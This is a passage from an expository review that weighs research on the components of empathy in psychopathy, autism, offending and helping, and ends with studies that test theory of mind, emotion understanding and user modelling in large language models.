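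The statistical evidence that the psychopathic prisoners were more lenient is borderline. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.79-point difference runs from about zero to 1.6 points. Young and colleagues' main test, of whether the groups responded differently to particular combinations of intention and outcome, was significant (p = 0.02). A second analysis, which treats the 48 stories as the sample, gave a much stronger result (p = 0.001), but it shows only that the difference was not due to a few odd stories. It cannot show that other psychopathic prisoners would respond the same way, because the same 45 men gave all the ratings.

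The researchers also tested 19 prisoners with intermediate psychopathy scores, whose ratings closely matched those of the non-psychopathic men. Across all 64 prisoners, the correlation between psychopathy and leniency about accidents was weak and not significant (0.22, p = 0.08). Perhaps only severe psychopathy changes these judgments, but the result in 20 men could also be due to chance.

Even if both group differences are real, they may not come from the components the researchers propose. If blame for Grace is the impact of the death minus the weight given to her innocent belief, an ordinary person with values of 6 and 3 would assign her a blame of 3. A man with psychopathy might feel less about the death, which gives 4 − 3 = 1. But someone unusually attentive to other people's beliefs would assign the same blame, since 6 − 5 = 1. Young and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a brain-imaging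 study in which people with more activity in regions linked to theory of mind were more forgiving of accidents.

The same ambiguity affects the result in autism. An autistic person might blame Grace more because her belief carries little weight (6 − 1 = 5), or because the death is more upsetting (8 − 3 = 5). The second explanation is plausible because autistic people report more personal distress than others do. Harsh judgment of accidents would then result from affect rather than poor mind-reading.

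Attempted harm helps to separate these explanations because nobody gets hurt, so only Grace's intention counts against her. Someone who could not take that intention into account would see a woman putting sugar in her friend's coffee and find nothing wrong. The autistic adults condemned attempted poisoning as much as the comparison group did. They clearly understood what Grace was trying to do, so a simple failure to grasp intentions cannot explain their difficulty judging accidental harm.

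In 2010, Young and colleagues used a magnetic pulse to disrupt activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region linked to theory of mind, and people judged attempted harms more leniently. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also judge attempted harms more leniently, but they judge accidents normally. Both groups differ from the autistic adults, whose judgments were unusual for accidents and normal for attempts.

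A better explanation may be that autistic people know what Grace believed but have trouble using that knowledge to hold back their reaction to the death. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* proposes a model in which moral judgment depends on emotional arousal, theory of mind and inhibitory control. However, the model assumes that inhibitory control is intact in autism and predicts difficulty with harmful intentions as well as harmless ones. The evidence supports only part of this prediction.

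Later studies have mostly found that autistic people judge accidents more harshly than non-autistic people do. *Divergent roles* cites several such studies and one exception, by Baez and colleagues. Other groups show the same pattern. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports that institutionalised adolescents judged accidental harm to be worse than attempted harm, while a comparison group did the opposite. The institutionalised adolescents also did worse on tests of theory of mind, and their poorer performance was associated with their harsher judgments. That supports a role for cognitive empathy, although growing up in an institution could affect theory of mind and moral judgment separately. Young children, whose theory of mind is still developing, also judge accidents more harshly than adults do.

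The averages in the table show a problem with the explanation for psychopathy. If the psychopathic prisoners were simply less moved by a death, it should have lowered their ratings less than the other prisoners' whether or not Grace meant harm. When she meant no harm, her friend's death did lower their rating less, by 1.54 points compared with 2.18 for the non-psychopathic prisoners. But when she meant harm, the death lowered the two groups' ratings almost equally, by 1.03 and 1.01 points. The scale may hide part of the death's effect in that case, since ratings of intentional harm were already close to the minimum.

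Another explanation from Young and colleagues, similar to the attention account of the dot task, is that psychopathic men may focus on Grace's innocent intention and neglect the outcome. On its own, this does not easily account for attempted harm, where intention and outcome also conflict but the two groups gave almost the same ratings.

A third explanation, that psychopathic men are less inclined to think Grace was careless, fits the data better. When something terrible happens, people start to doubt that the person responsible was innocent. They may think that Grace should have known better than to use an unfamiliar powder in a chemical plant. A harmless outcome does not make them doubt an evil intention in the same way. If psychopathic men doubt Grace's innocence less, they will be more lenient about accidents and no different on the other versions. Young and colleagues attribute this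 doubt partly to the emotional impact of the outcome, so affect may still be the ultimate cause. But it would act through a belief about negligence, and the researchers did not ask the prisoners whether they thought Grace had been careless.

It is also debatable whether the psychopathic prisoners' answer is a mistake. The container was labeled "sugar", and Grace had no obvious reason to doubt it. Many people would say on reflection that she did nothing wrong, and that those who blame her are letting a terrible outcome distort their judgment.

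### What philosophers have inferred

These findings bear on an old dispute over whether moral judgment comes from reason or feeling. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopathy is a problem for rationalism, the view that moral judgments are products of reason. Psychopathic people appear to reason and understand other minds fairly well, but respond weakly to other people's distress. If they also fail to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, the failure must come from a deficit in affect. Jesse Prinz used psychopathy to support the stronger view that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes.

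Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that empathy cannot be necessary for being a moral agent. Autistic people, she said, have trouble with empathy, yet many are conscientious and hold firm moral convictions, which they sometimes reach by reasoning explicitly about fairness and consistency. In her view, moral agency depends on a concern to act for good reasons, which psychopathic people lack.

One objection to Kennett's argument is that it conflates cognitive and affective empathy. If autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy but respond to other people's distress, their morality could rest on the feelings that Nichols has in mind. Her argument would be stronger if it concerned only autistic people with severe alexithymia who also respond weakly to distress. If their moral convictions were as firm as anybody's, affective empathy would look much less important. *Divergent roles* shows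 why researchers need to separate autism from alexithymia. Its sample of autistic adults judged dilemmas much as others did because two influences cancelled out. Autistic traits went with less willingness to sacrifice one person for the greater good, and alexithymic traits went with more.

Nichols's argument has a weaker foundation than Kennett's because it relies heavily on Blair's 1995 study of 20 men. In 2017, Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths criticized philosophers writing about psychopathy for tending to select findings that suit their arguments and overlook contrary ones. Research on the moral/conventional task is an example. Aharoni and colleagues' study, which was five times the size of Blair's and ruled out his main alternative explanation, did not find an overall deficit. Levy describes the account based on the task as popular "but highly controversial". Nichols could not have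 known about a study published ten years later, but anyone who repeats his argument today should address it.

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths have since extended this criticism to forensic practice. In *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) Psychopaths Dangerous, Untreatable, and Without Conscience?* (2020), they reviewed the evidence for three common beliefs about people with high scores. They concluded that high scores predict crime to some extent, but found no evidence that high scores predict a lack of conscience. This undermines arguments that assume a deficit, although, like Larsen and colleagues' later review of empathy, it does not rule one out.

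Someone who sides with Prinz can accept that psychopathic offenders pass these tests but deny that they make genuine moral judgments. On this view, an offender who calls stealing "wrong" is reporting what other people think, much as an atheist might explain what is sinful. Marshall and colleagues quote a 1962 paper that said psychopathic people "know the words, but not the music". This may be true, but it changes the argument, because the tests were supposed to show that people without normal affect cannot tell right from wrong. If a correct answer counts as a moral judgment only when the right feeling comes with it, the tests cannot provide evidence that feeling is necessary.

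Many philosophers would argue that a man who says stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance at all to steal does not really believe it. They would appeal to motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have at least some motivation not to do it. Externalists think he could believe that stealing is wrong and simply not care. Both sides can accept the same data about what psychopathic people say and do, so more data of this kind will not settle the question.

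### Knowing that an act is wrong and being moved by it

A person can know that others condemn an act, condemn it himself, expect to feel guilty about it, and refrain from it, but he can also do some of these without the others. Much of the apparent conflict in research on psychopathy comes from studies that measured different ones.

One study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* tested whether people high in psychopathy misunderstand what society considers wrong or understand it but don't share its standards. American participants with different levels of psychopathic traits judged moral dilemmas, some saying whether they themselves found an action acceptable and others whether society would. Psychopathic traits should be equally related to both kinds of answer if people only misunderstand society's standards, but related only to personal answers if they understand those standards and don't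 share them. The results suggested that both factors play a part, so the claim that people high in psychopathy know what is wrong but don't care is too simple, even for ordinary adults.

The wording of a question can also shift it from judgment to behaviour. "Is it acceptable to push the man?" is about judgment, while "Would you push him?" is about what someone would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) found that psychopathic traits affected answers only to the second kind of question. Cima and colleagues asked "Would you?", so what they call judgment is closer to choice. Their finding of no difference is odd, because Tassy and colleagues' results predict a difference on this kind of question. Cima and colleagues' small sample may be the reason.

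Guilt is another way to separate knowing from being moved. *Anticipation of guilt for everyday moral transgressions* reports brain scans of two groups. The first group rated how guilty they would feel about everyday acts that harm somebody else, and the second, of 32 people, rated how wrong the same acts were. In the second group, psychopathic traits had no significant relationship with judgments of wrongness, but a sample that small could have missed a true correlation of about 0.35 in either direction. Still, the result agrees with Jones and colleagues' study, in which boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less about their victims' feelings, and with the pooled finding that harm matters less to people with more psychopathic traits.

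The distinction is important in law because some legal scholars argue that courts should not hold psychopathic offenders responsible if they lack moral knowledge. Marshall and colleagues think their results cast doubt on this argument, and the redesigned moral/conventional task gives another reason to doubt it. A lawyer could argue instead that a man who knows an act is wrong but cannot be motivated by that knowledge is less responsible for it. This defence would need evidence about what motivates him rather than what he knows.

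Maguire and colleagues suggest that autistic people may hurt others unintentionally because they misread a situation, and that they feel bad once they believe they have caused harm. For example, an autistic man who makes a blunt remark about a colleague's weight may not realise that he has humiliated them, even if he knows that humiliating people is wrong and is horrified at the thought of doing it.

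## Which component of empathy predicts helping and harming

People do not always act on their moral judgments, so the component of empathy that shapes how they judge Grace may not be the one that stops them from hurting a colleague or leads them to comfort her. Ruth, Daniel and Mina each illustrate one candidate. Ruth understands why her colleague is crying, Daniel feels bad when she cries, and Mina wants her to be all right. If other people's distress stops us from being cruel, as Blair's mechanism implies, Ruth should be the most likely of the three to hurt someone. If helping comes from empathic concern, Mina should be the most likely to stay, because Daniel can also feel better by leaving.

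### Aggression

*The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) pooled 106 results from community, student and criminal samples of adults. The correlation between empathy and aggression was only −0.11, about as weak as the one between psychopathic traits and scores on theory-of-mind tests. It was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression. These weak correlations surprised the researchers because many treatments for aggressive offenders try to increase empathy.

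The weak correlation may partly reflect how researchers measure empathy. Most of the studies used one of a few self-report questionnaires, which typically run from indifference to warmth. Someone who enjoys seeing people suffer gets the same bottom score as someone who does not care, even though a sadist has to notice his victim's pain to enjoy it and so does not simply lack a response. Two of the three researchers later wrote a questionnaire that also covers pleasure in other people's pain, and its scores had moderate to strong associations with aggression.

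In children and adolescents, callousness predicts aggression better than empathy scores do. *Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits* (Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) pooled 192 results. Aggression's correlations with empathy ranged from −0.06 to −0.26, depending on the kind of empathy and aggression, while its correlations with callous-unemotional traits ranged from 0.30 to 0.37. These traits include low concern and low guilt, so the difference could mean that caring matters more than sharing feelings. However, the usual inventory of these traits includes an item on whether the child cares whom they hurt to get what they want. A boy who hits classmates to take their phones will probably score as callous on that item, so part of the correlation arises because the inventory partly measures aggression itself.

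An average across all aggression may also combine different problems. Proactive aggression is a way to get something, while reactive aggression is a response to provocation. According to *Direct and indirect effects of interpersonal callousness on aggression* (2025), callous people fairly consistently show weak affective empathy, which is a major cause of aggression, but the precise effect of cognitive empathy is unclear. Poor perspective-taking is more typical of reactive aggression. For example, a man who mistakes an accidental shove for an insult may hit back, while a mugger may fully understand his victim's fear and not care.

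### Offending

Offending seems to be more strongly associated with low cognitive empathy than with low affective empathy. Jolliffe and Farrington (2004), in *Empathy and Offending*, reviewed 35 studies and found that offenders differed from other people more in cognitive than in affective empathy. Van Langen, Wissink and colleagues (2014), in *The relation between empathy and offending*, pooled 38 studies of 6,631 people. The offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy and 0.19 lower on affective empathy. Campos and colleagues found almost the same figures in antisocial groups, though their analysis probably includes many of the same studies.

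This is the opposite of what we would expect if sharing other people's feelings kept us from harming them. If a burglar understands how frightened a householder will be but is not bothered by it, that fear gives him no reason to stop. His understanding might even help him choose a victim.

One possible reply is that people have to understand a feeling before they can respond to it. A teenager who thinks that the woman whose bag he snatched is merely annoyed cannot share or care about her terror. A cognitive deficit could therefore weaken restraint against harming others, even in someone who would respond normally if he knew what his victim felt. But the difference between offenders and others could also come from intelligence, impulsivity or the choice of questionnaire.

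**Intelligence and social class.** Jolliffe and Farrington found that the difference in empathy between offenders and non-offenders disappeared when studies controlled for socioeconomic status. Controlling for intelligence eliminated the difference for sex offenders and reduced it for mixed groups of offenders. Ttofi, Farrington and Piquero report that high intelligence protects against offending to different degrees in high-risk and low-risk groups, so intelligence is more than a nuisance variable.

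In an invented example, intelligence correlates at −0.3 with offending and at 0.4 with cognitive empathy scores. Even if cognitive empathy had no effect of its own, it would correlate with offending at −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12. This corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two equal-sized groups, more than half of the 0.43 that van Langen and colleagues found. Intelligence probably helps people less when they rate how upset they get, so it would produce a smaller difference in affective empathy.

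Controlling for social class can also hide a real effect. If growing up poor leaves some children worse at telling what others think and feel, and this leads some of them into crime, then matching offenders and non-offenders on class removes part of the link between empathy and crime that researchers want to measure.

Jolliffe and Farrington also recommend matching groups on impulsivity. On the IRI, people report whether they try to imagine being in someone else's position before criticising them. Impulsive people will seldom do this, and they are also more likely to commit a crime on the spur of the moment, so impulsivity could explain some of the link between weak perspective taking and offending. As this explanation predicts, disinhibited people in Burghart and Mier's data reported a larger weakness in perspective taking than in concern.

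In *Empatía y delincuencia juvenil*, Férriz, Sobral and Gómez-Fraguela (2018) pooled studies of adolescents with officially recorded offences. After they corrected for unreliable measurement, offending correlated −0.22 with cognitive empathy and −0.14 with affective empathy. The next table gives their results for individual questionnaires.

| Correlation with offending | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
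|---|---|---|
| Hogan Empathy Scale | −0.21 | not used |
| Interpersonal Reactivity Index | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Basic Empathy Scale | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.12 |

The Hogan scale dates from 1969 and takes its items from general personality inventories, so it may partly measure social confidence and an even temper. Jolliffe and Farrington had already suspected that the choice of scale explained the strong cognitive result in their review. On the Basic Empathy Scale, which they later developed to separate the two components, affective empathy has a stronger correlation (−0.12) than cognitive empathy (−0.05). However, the cognitive figure comes from only three samples, and the difference could be due to chance.

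One 1986 study contributed 3,953 of the 10,965 adolescents in the cognitive analysis and found a correlation of −0.23. Before correction for unreliability, the overall averages are about −0.16 for cognitive empathy and −0.11 for affective empathy. Without the 1986 study, the cognitive average would be about −0.13, and most of the gap between the two would disappear.

Tests of empathy have produced conflicting results, even though they might seem a better guide than questionnaires. *Emotion recognition and cognitive empathy deficits in adolescent offenders* describes a task in which 46 adolescents saw people getting hurt on purpose or by accident. The offenders were worse at understanding whether the harm was intentional, even after adjustment for age and education, but did not differ significantly in concern or discomfort. A study this small would miss a difference of half a standard deviation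 in concern more often than not.

In pooled results from 128 studies of bullying, covering 187,454 children and adolescents, bullies had less cognitive and affective empathy, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.22, but no deficit in theory of mind. If the empathy scores mostly reflect how children describe themselves, ability and habit may differ here too, with bullies able to work out how their victims feel but seldom doing so.

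### Does understanding make callous people more dangerous?

Many people fear that the worst offenders are callous people who read others well, because they can find people's weak spots, whereas a callous person without that insight is merely unpleasant. If so, psychopathic traits should be linked to more crime among people who are good at understanding others.

Almailabi (2026), in *Youth psychopathic traits and delinquent behavior among adolescents*, found the opposite in 171 young offenders living in nine detention centres in Saudi Arabia. They reported their own psychopathic traits (P), cognitive empathy (C), readiness to excuse harmful acts (M), and delinquent acts over the past year. With every variable in standard deviations, the model was

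delinquency = 0.217P − 0.344C − 0.175PC + 0.153M

If cognitive empathy made callous adolescents more dangerous, the coefficient of the product term, PC, should be positive. It is −0.175, so the slope for psychopathic traits is 0.217 − 0.175C. An increase of one standard deviation in psychopathic traits goes with 0.39 standard deviations more delinquency when cognitive empathy is one standard deviation below average, but only 0.04 more when it is one above.

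Almailabi warns against concluding from this that understanding others restrains callous adolescents, since he collected all the data at one time. The adolescents also rated their own understanding, and Utanğaç and Lander found that such ratings can be almost unrelated to performance on tests. An adolescent who wants to make a good impression may claim to understand people and also deny his offences. Psychopathic traits can also make less difference to the number of offences reported among adolescents who report very few, because nobody can report fewer than zero.

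The study also sampled only offenders who had been caught. Callous adolescents with real insight may talk their way out of trouble, in which case the study would have missed the people the popular fear is about. The delinquency score counts acts such as theft and assault, but not successful manipulation. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that insight makes callous young offenders commit more ordinary crimes, but it is little evidence about confidence tricksters.

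The study did not measure affective empathy. When Almailabi entered three kinds of psychopathic trait separately, grandiose and manipulative traits were associated with delinquency (0.225), but callous-unemotional traits were not significantly associated with it (0.111). This gives little support to the idea that a lack of feeling drove these adolescents to offend, although the three kinds of trait overlapped too much for the analysis to separate them well.

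### Concern and the chance to leave

In experiments on helping, unlike in research on crime, psychologists can change how much concern people feel and watch what they do. The American psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades on such experiments. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), his summary for the National Humanities Center, describes his empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that concern for another person produces a desire for that person's welfare as an end in itself. Despite its name, the hypothesis is about concern rather than shared feeling.

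The main rival explanation is that people help in order to stop feeling bad. Batson tested this by varying how easily participants could leave. Someone who only wants to end their own discomfort should help when they cannot leave and leave when they can. If they want the other person to feel better, they should help in either case, because leaving would not achieve that.

Batson and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1981. It worked as follows:

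1. A student watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive painful electric shocks. In fact Elaine was acting on a videotape.
2. The student had read a description of Elaine's values and interests, which either resembled her own or did not. Resemblance was meant to increase her concern.
3. The researchers told her either that she could leave after the first two rounds of shocks or that she had to watch them all.
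4. They then asked whether she would take Elaine's place.

| Students who took Elaine's place | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023) illustrates the hypothesis with results from the easy-escape condition, in which students were free to leave. Most left when Elaine seemed different from them, but nearly all stayed to help when she seemed similar.

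With 11 students in each condition, the 18 and 91 per cent are 2 and 10 people, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.002). But Batson's argument also depends on the rise from 18 to 64 per cent, as evidence that students helped for their own comfort. That rise, from 2 people to 7, is not significant on its own (p is about 0.08), so the argument relies on replications. In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments have used this design, and that easy escape consistently reduces helping when concern is low.

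Students who leave the room may still think about Elaine, so one who expects to feel bad later might help for her own sake even when she is free to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a 2009 experiment in which Stocks and colleagues varied how easily people expected to forget the victim. People who felt concern for the victim still helped when they expected to forget easily.

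Another objection, which Robert Cialdini and colleagues raised in 1997, is that people help when they feel at one with the victim. They measured this feeling by how far participants overlapped two circles representing themselves and the other person, and by how readily they would say "we". In their three studies, concern had no additional effect on helping once they took this feeling into account. Batson's group criticised the methods and found an effect of concern in two experiments of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that it is far from clear what the circles measure, since few people think they are literally somebody else.

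McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the basic link between concern and helping in a preregistered online study of 680 people in 2018. It is harder to establish whether the motive is purely altruistic. A concerned person might help to obey a social norm or because she thinks God is watching, and Batson's experiments do not rule out either possibility. The motive matters less for predicting conduct, since in all these cases the concerned person stays to help when she could leave.

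These experiments separate concern from personal distress, but not from shared feeling. A student who thinks Elaine is like her may care more about Elaine and also share more of her fear. Both could therefore have contributed to the 91 per cent figure.

### Helping strangers at a cost

Everyday helping mostly takes effort, and rarely involves deciding whether to take someone's electric shocks. In 2017, Patricia Lockwood and colleagues asked people to squeeze a handle to earn money, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. Participants chose strenuous squeezes less often for the stranger, and squeezed less hard when they did. If low concern is central to psychopathy, people with more psychopathic traits should show a larger gap between effort for themselves and effort for the stranger.

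In 2021, Jo Cutler and colleagues had 152 adults learn by trial and error which choices earned rewards. People with more of the affective and interpersonal traits of psychopathy learned more slowly when the rewards went to someone else. Learning speed is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but slower learning could reflect inattention to other people's rewards as much as indifference to their welfare. Pooled studies of children also link callous-unemotional traits to less helpful behaviour, but low helpfulness is part of how psychologists define those traits.

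In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 other adults. The donors' right amygdala was larger and responded more to frightened faces, and those with stronger responses were better at recognising fear. Marsh and colleagues presented this as the opposite of the pattern in psychopathy, and it fits Blair's view that sensitivity to distress matters for how people treat each other.

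In a later study, published in 2017, the same group found that donors' willingness to give up money for other people fell less sharply as those people became more distant from them. In 2018, the group compared 25 donors with 27 other people and found that the donors' brain responses to a stranger's pain overlapped more with their responses to their own pain. These extreme altruists may therefore combine unusually wide concern with unusually strong shared feeling. However, the samples were small, and overlapping activity in the insula is weak evidence of shared feeling, for the reasons given earlier. The researchers also tested people who had already donated, and donating may have changed how they responded.

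In a 2021 study, Yang Hu and colleagues offered autistic and non-autistic participants money for themselves if they let a morally bad cause benefit too. The autistic participants were much more likely to refuse. Hu and colleagues suggest that the autistic participants judged the consequences of their actions more severely and followed a rule against serving a bad cause.

If so, their refusal may have come from principle rather than from any of the three components. Nobody in the experiment was visibly distressed, and a person does not need to read faces or share feelings to decide that taking dirty money is wrong. This resembles the conscientiousness that Kennett described in autistic people. The result also casts doubt on the assumption that poorer cognitive empathy leads to worse behaviour, though turning down money in a laboratory is easier than resisting a bribe. Many people would say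 that the autistic participants behaved better than the comparison group, so it is debatable whether their refusals should count as a symptom.

### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that affective empathy is a poor moral guide. He compares it to a spotlight that focuses on one person at a time. He says it is also biased towards people who are nearby, attractive or like us, and insensitive to the difference between a hundred deaths and a thousand. He prefers what he calls rational compassion, which means caring about others' welfare and reasoning about how to improve it. Jesse Prinz made a similar argument in 2011.

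One of Bloom's main examples is an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants learned about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. They could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed it more. Participants told to imagine her feelings were more likely to move her up. Bloom also cites the weak correlation between empathy and aggression as evidence that a lack of empathy does not explain much violence.

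The Sheri Summers experiment shows that imagining one child's feelings can lead people to act unfairly. But Batson used that instruction to increase empathic concern, which is the component Bloom wants to keep. Mina could wrong other people as easily as Daniel could, by caring so much about her colleague that she neglects everyone else. If concern is also biased, rational compassion must rely on reasoning to correct the bias, and reasoning could correct biased shared feeling too.

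Other critics deny that the bias is fixed. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that people have considerable control over when they empathise and can learn to empathise with outsiders. The evidence from the kidney donors suggests that people who respond strongly to others' distress can also be generous to strangers. This does not refute Bloom, because the donors might give out of concern and share pain only as a by-product.

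Bloom's argument is stronger on choosing whom to help than on why people help at all. A hospital should not order its waiting list by whose story is most moving. But someone who reads that a distant famine threatens a million people may need to feel something about one of them before she gives anything. The correlation of −0.11 does not settle whether helping requires such feeling, because it concerns aggression, and refraining from violence is quite different from donating a kidney.

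### Can concern exist without shared feeling?

Autistic people report less concern and more personal distress than others do, so the two clearly differ. Researchers who add them together lose the information that best predicts whether someone will stay or leave.

Concern and shared feeling are harder to separate. In Brazil and colleagues' student survey, psychopathic traits went with less caring, but not with less sharing once caring was held constant. This suggests a person can share feelings without caring. Bloom illustrates the reverse with a parent who isn't afraid of a barking dog but, out of concern, comforts a child who is terrified of it.

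Very young children also help when there is no distress to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Felix Warneken and colleagues in which 18-month-olds crossed a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy. They may have wanted to help, although past praise could also explain it.

Training studies suggest that adults can shift from sharing another person's distress to responding with compassion. In 2014, Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues trained volunteers first to share the feelings of people in distressing films, and then to respond with compassion. The first training made them feel worse, and the second reversed this and increased pleasant feelings. Compassion may help people manage the distress they have picked up from others. Simply Psychology's *Empathy, Sympathy, And Emotion Regulation*, summarizing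 a 2024 meta-analysis, similarly suggests that regulating their own distress lets children concentrate on what the other person needs.

These examples show, at most, that people can feel concern on a particular occasion without sharing the other person's feeling, but they leave open whether concern could develop in someone who had never shared feelings. The parent has been frightened before, and Klimecki's volunteers learned compassion only after practising shared feeling. Batson's escape experiment would be a useful test in autistic adults with severe alexithymia. If bodily measures confirmed that they had always responded weakly to other people's distress, and they still took Elaine's place when they were free to leave, their concern could hardly depend on sharing her pain.

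## What tests of language models measure: reading feelings and responding to them

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and is usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers can test its cognitive empathy much as they test a person's, by giving it the same stories and answer choices that psychologists give to prisoners and autistic adults. Affective empathy is harder to test because a model has no heart rate or sweat glands, and what it writes about its own feelings depends partly on how its developer trained it to talk about them.

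### Theory of mind and emotional understanding

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave a set of theory-of-mind tests to 1,907 people, two of OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse on faux pas stories, such as one in which a guest calls her host's new curtains hideous. Its answers identified the remark as hurtful but left open whether the guest knew the curtains were new, because the story did not specify. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly, so its low score understated its ability. Llama 2 did better than people on these stories, apparently because it tended to answer that the speaker did not know. It gave the same answer for altered stories in which the speaker probably did know, so its high score overstated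 its ability.

Models also do well on tests of emotional understanding. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, five multiple-choice tests in which the test-taker chooses, for example, what someone in a given situation would feel. The models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the studies that validated the tests.

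In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tested both components of empathy in 11 models between June and November 2024. The table gives the cognitive results for the three strongest models. The first test involves explaining why characters in short stories say things that are not literally true, such as white lies. The second involves judging what people in described situations would feel, and the third involves choosing which of six emotions a photograph of someone's eyes shows. The human figures come from earlier studies.

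| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories (maximum 4) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 |
| Emotional understanding (share correct) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Emotions in the eyes (share correct) | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Williams and Rosman's data do not support their conclusion that large models "consistently" outperform humans at cognitive empathy. The first row compares the models with eight-year-olds, the best-scoring of several groups of children, so a perfect score there shows only that the models did better than children. The psychology students in the second row are a fairer comparison. GPT-4o scored about 0.8 standard deviations above the students' average, but the other two models scored about the same as the students.

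Only GPT-4o did better than people on the photographs, and the difference was not significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happy eyes 6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. These models are about two years old, so their mistakes with photographs are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### What happens when the items change

The classic test stories and discussions of their answers appear all over the internet, so a model may have learned the answers in training. Researchers check for this by changing the stories. In one false-belief task, a person sees a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" but can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

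Later models handle many changes of this kind, so researchers have looked for harder ones. In late 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for false-belief stories that models get wrong. On some sets of these stories, GPT-4o's accuracy was 9 per cent. The program selected the stories for their difficulty, so that figure does not measure the model's general ability. It does show that a model can have a high average on familiar stories and still fail on most of the stories in another set.

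Also in 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues tested whether models take a person's beliefs into account when predicting and judging what that person does. In one of their stories, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. They asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, what she will do next, and whether her behaviour is reasonable. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly about what the person knew, but it predicted behaviour correctly only about half the time. Its judgments of reasonableness were usually wrong, because it rated behaviour like Mary's as unreasonable even though the person could not have known about the problem. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did much better at both predicting and judging behaviour.

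Researchers distinguish literal theory of mind, which is answering questions about someone's beliefs, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's behaviour to those beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, discusses the gap between them. This gap resembles the one between ability and habit in Drayton and colleagues' dot task, since in both cases a good score on direct questions is weak evidence of what happens when nobody asks. The functional kind matters more for a chatbot, because a user may write "my mum's scan is tomorrow, can you fix this spreadsheet?" without asking the model to work out how she feels.

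### What a model represents about its user

In user modelling, a language model infers a user's beliefs, feelings, traits or goals from the conversation. Researchers can study this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about the user from the model's internal activity. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read a version of Llama 2's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. When they changed these estimates, the model's replies changed too, so the model was using the information. In the same year, Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that a probe of a language model could distinguish what a character in a story believes from what is true, and that altering the representations the probe used changed the model's theory-of-mind scores.

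In a newer study, *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) looked for representations of the user's feelings in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ran 4,000 short descriptions of emotional situations through the model, 400 for each of ten emotions. At each layer, they trained a probe on 80 per cent of the descriptions to identify the emotion, and tested it on the rest.

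| Method | Emotions identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Word counts alone | 54.6% |
| Probe before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Best probe (layer 11) | 63.6% |

The model represents something about the emotion beyond the words themselves, but not much. Counting words, with extra weight for rare ones, achieved more than four-fifths of the best probe's improvement over guessing. The probe was no better than word counts at distinguishing "afraid" from "terrified", though it separated "lonely" from "furious" 99 per cent of the time.

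Bollepally and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that the model gives to each earlier word when it produces the next one. While writing a reply, the model gave emotion-related words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention as the user's other words. But the researchers counted a word as emotion-related if its internal representation resembled that of the user's emotion, so the result may partly reflect how they chose the words. They also point out that neither a successful probe nor high attention shows that the information affected the reply. Chen's and Zhu's studies provide stronger evidence on this point because the researchers changed the representation and observed what happened.

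### A questionnaire about tender feelings

Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire. Respondents rate how often each of 16 statements is true of them, from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Eight statements describe empathy, such as having tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than oneself. The other eight describe a lack of it, such as getting irritated when someone cries. Scorers are supposed to reverse the ratings of these eight, so that "never" earns 4 points. Totals can range from 0 to 64.

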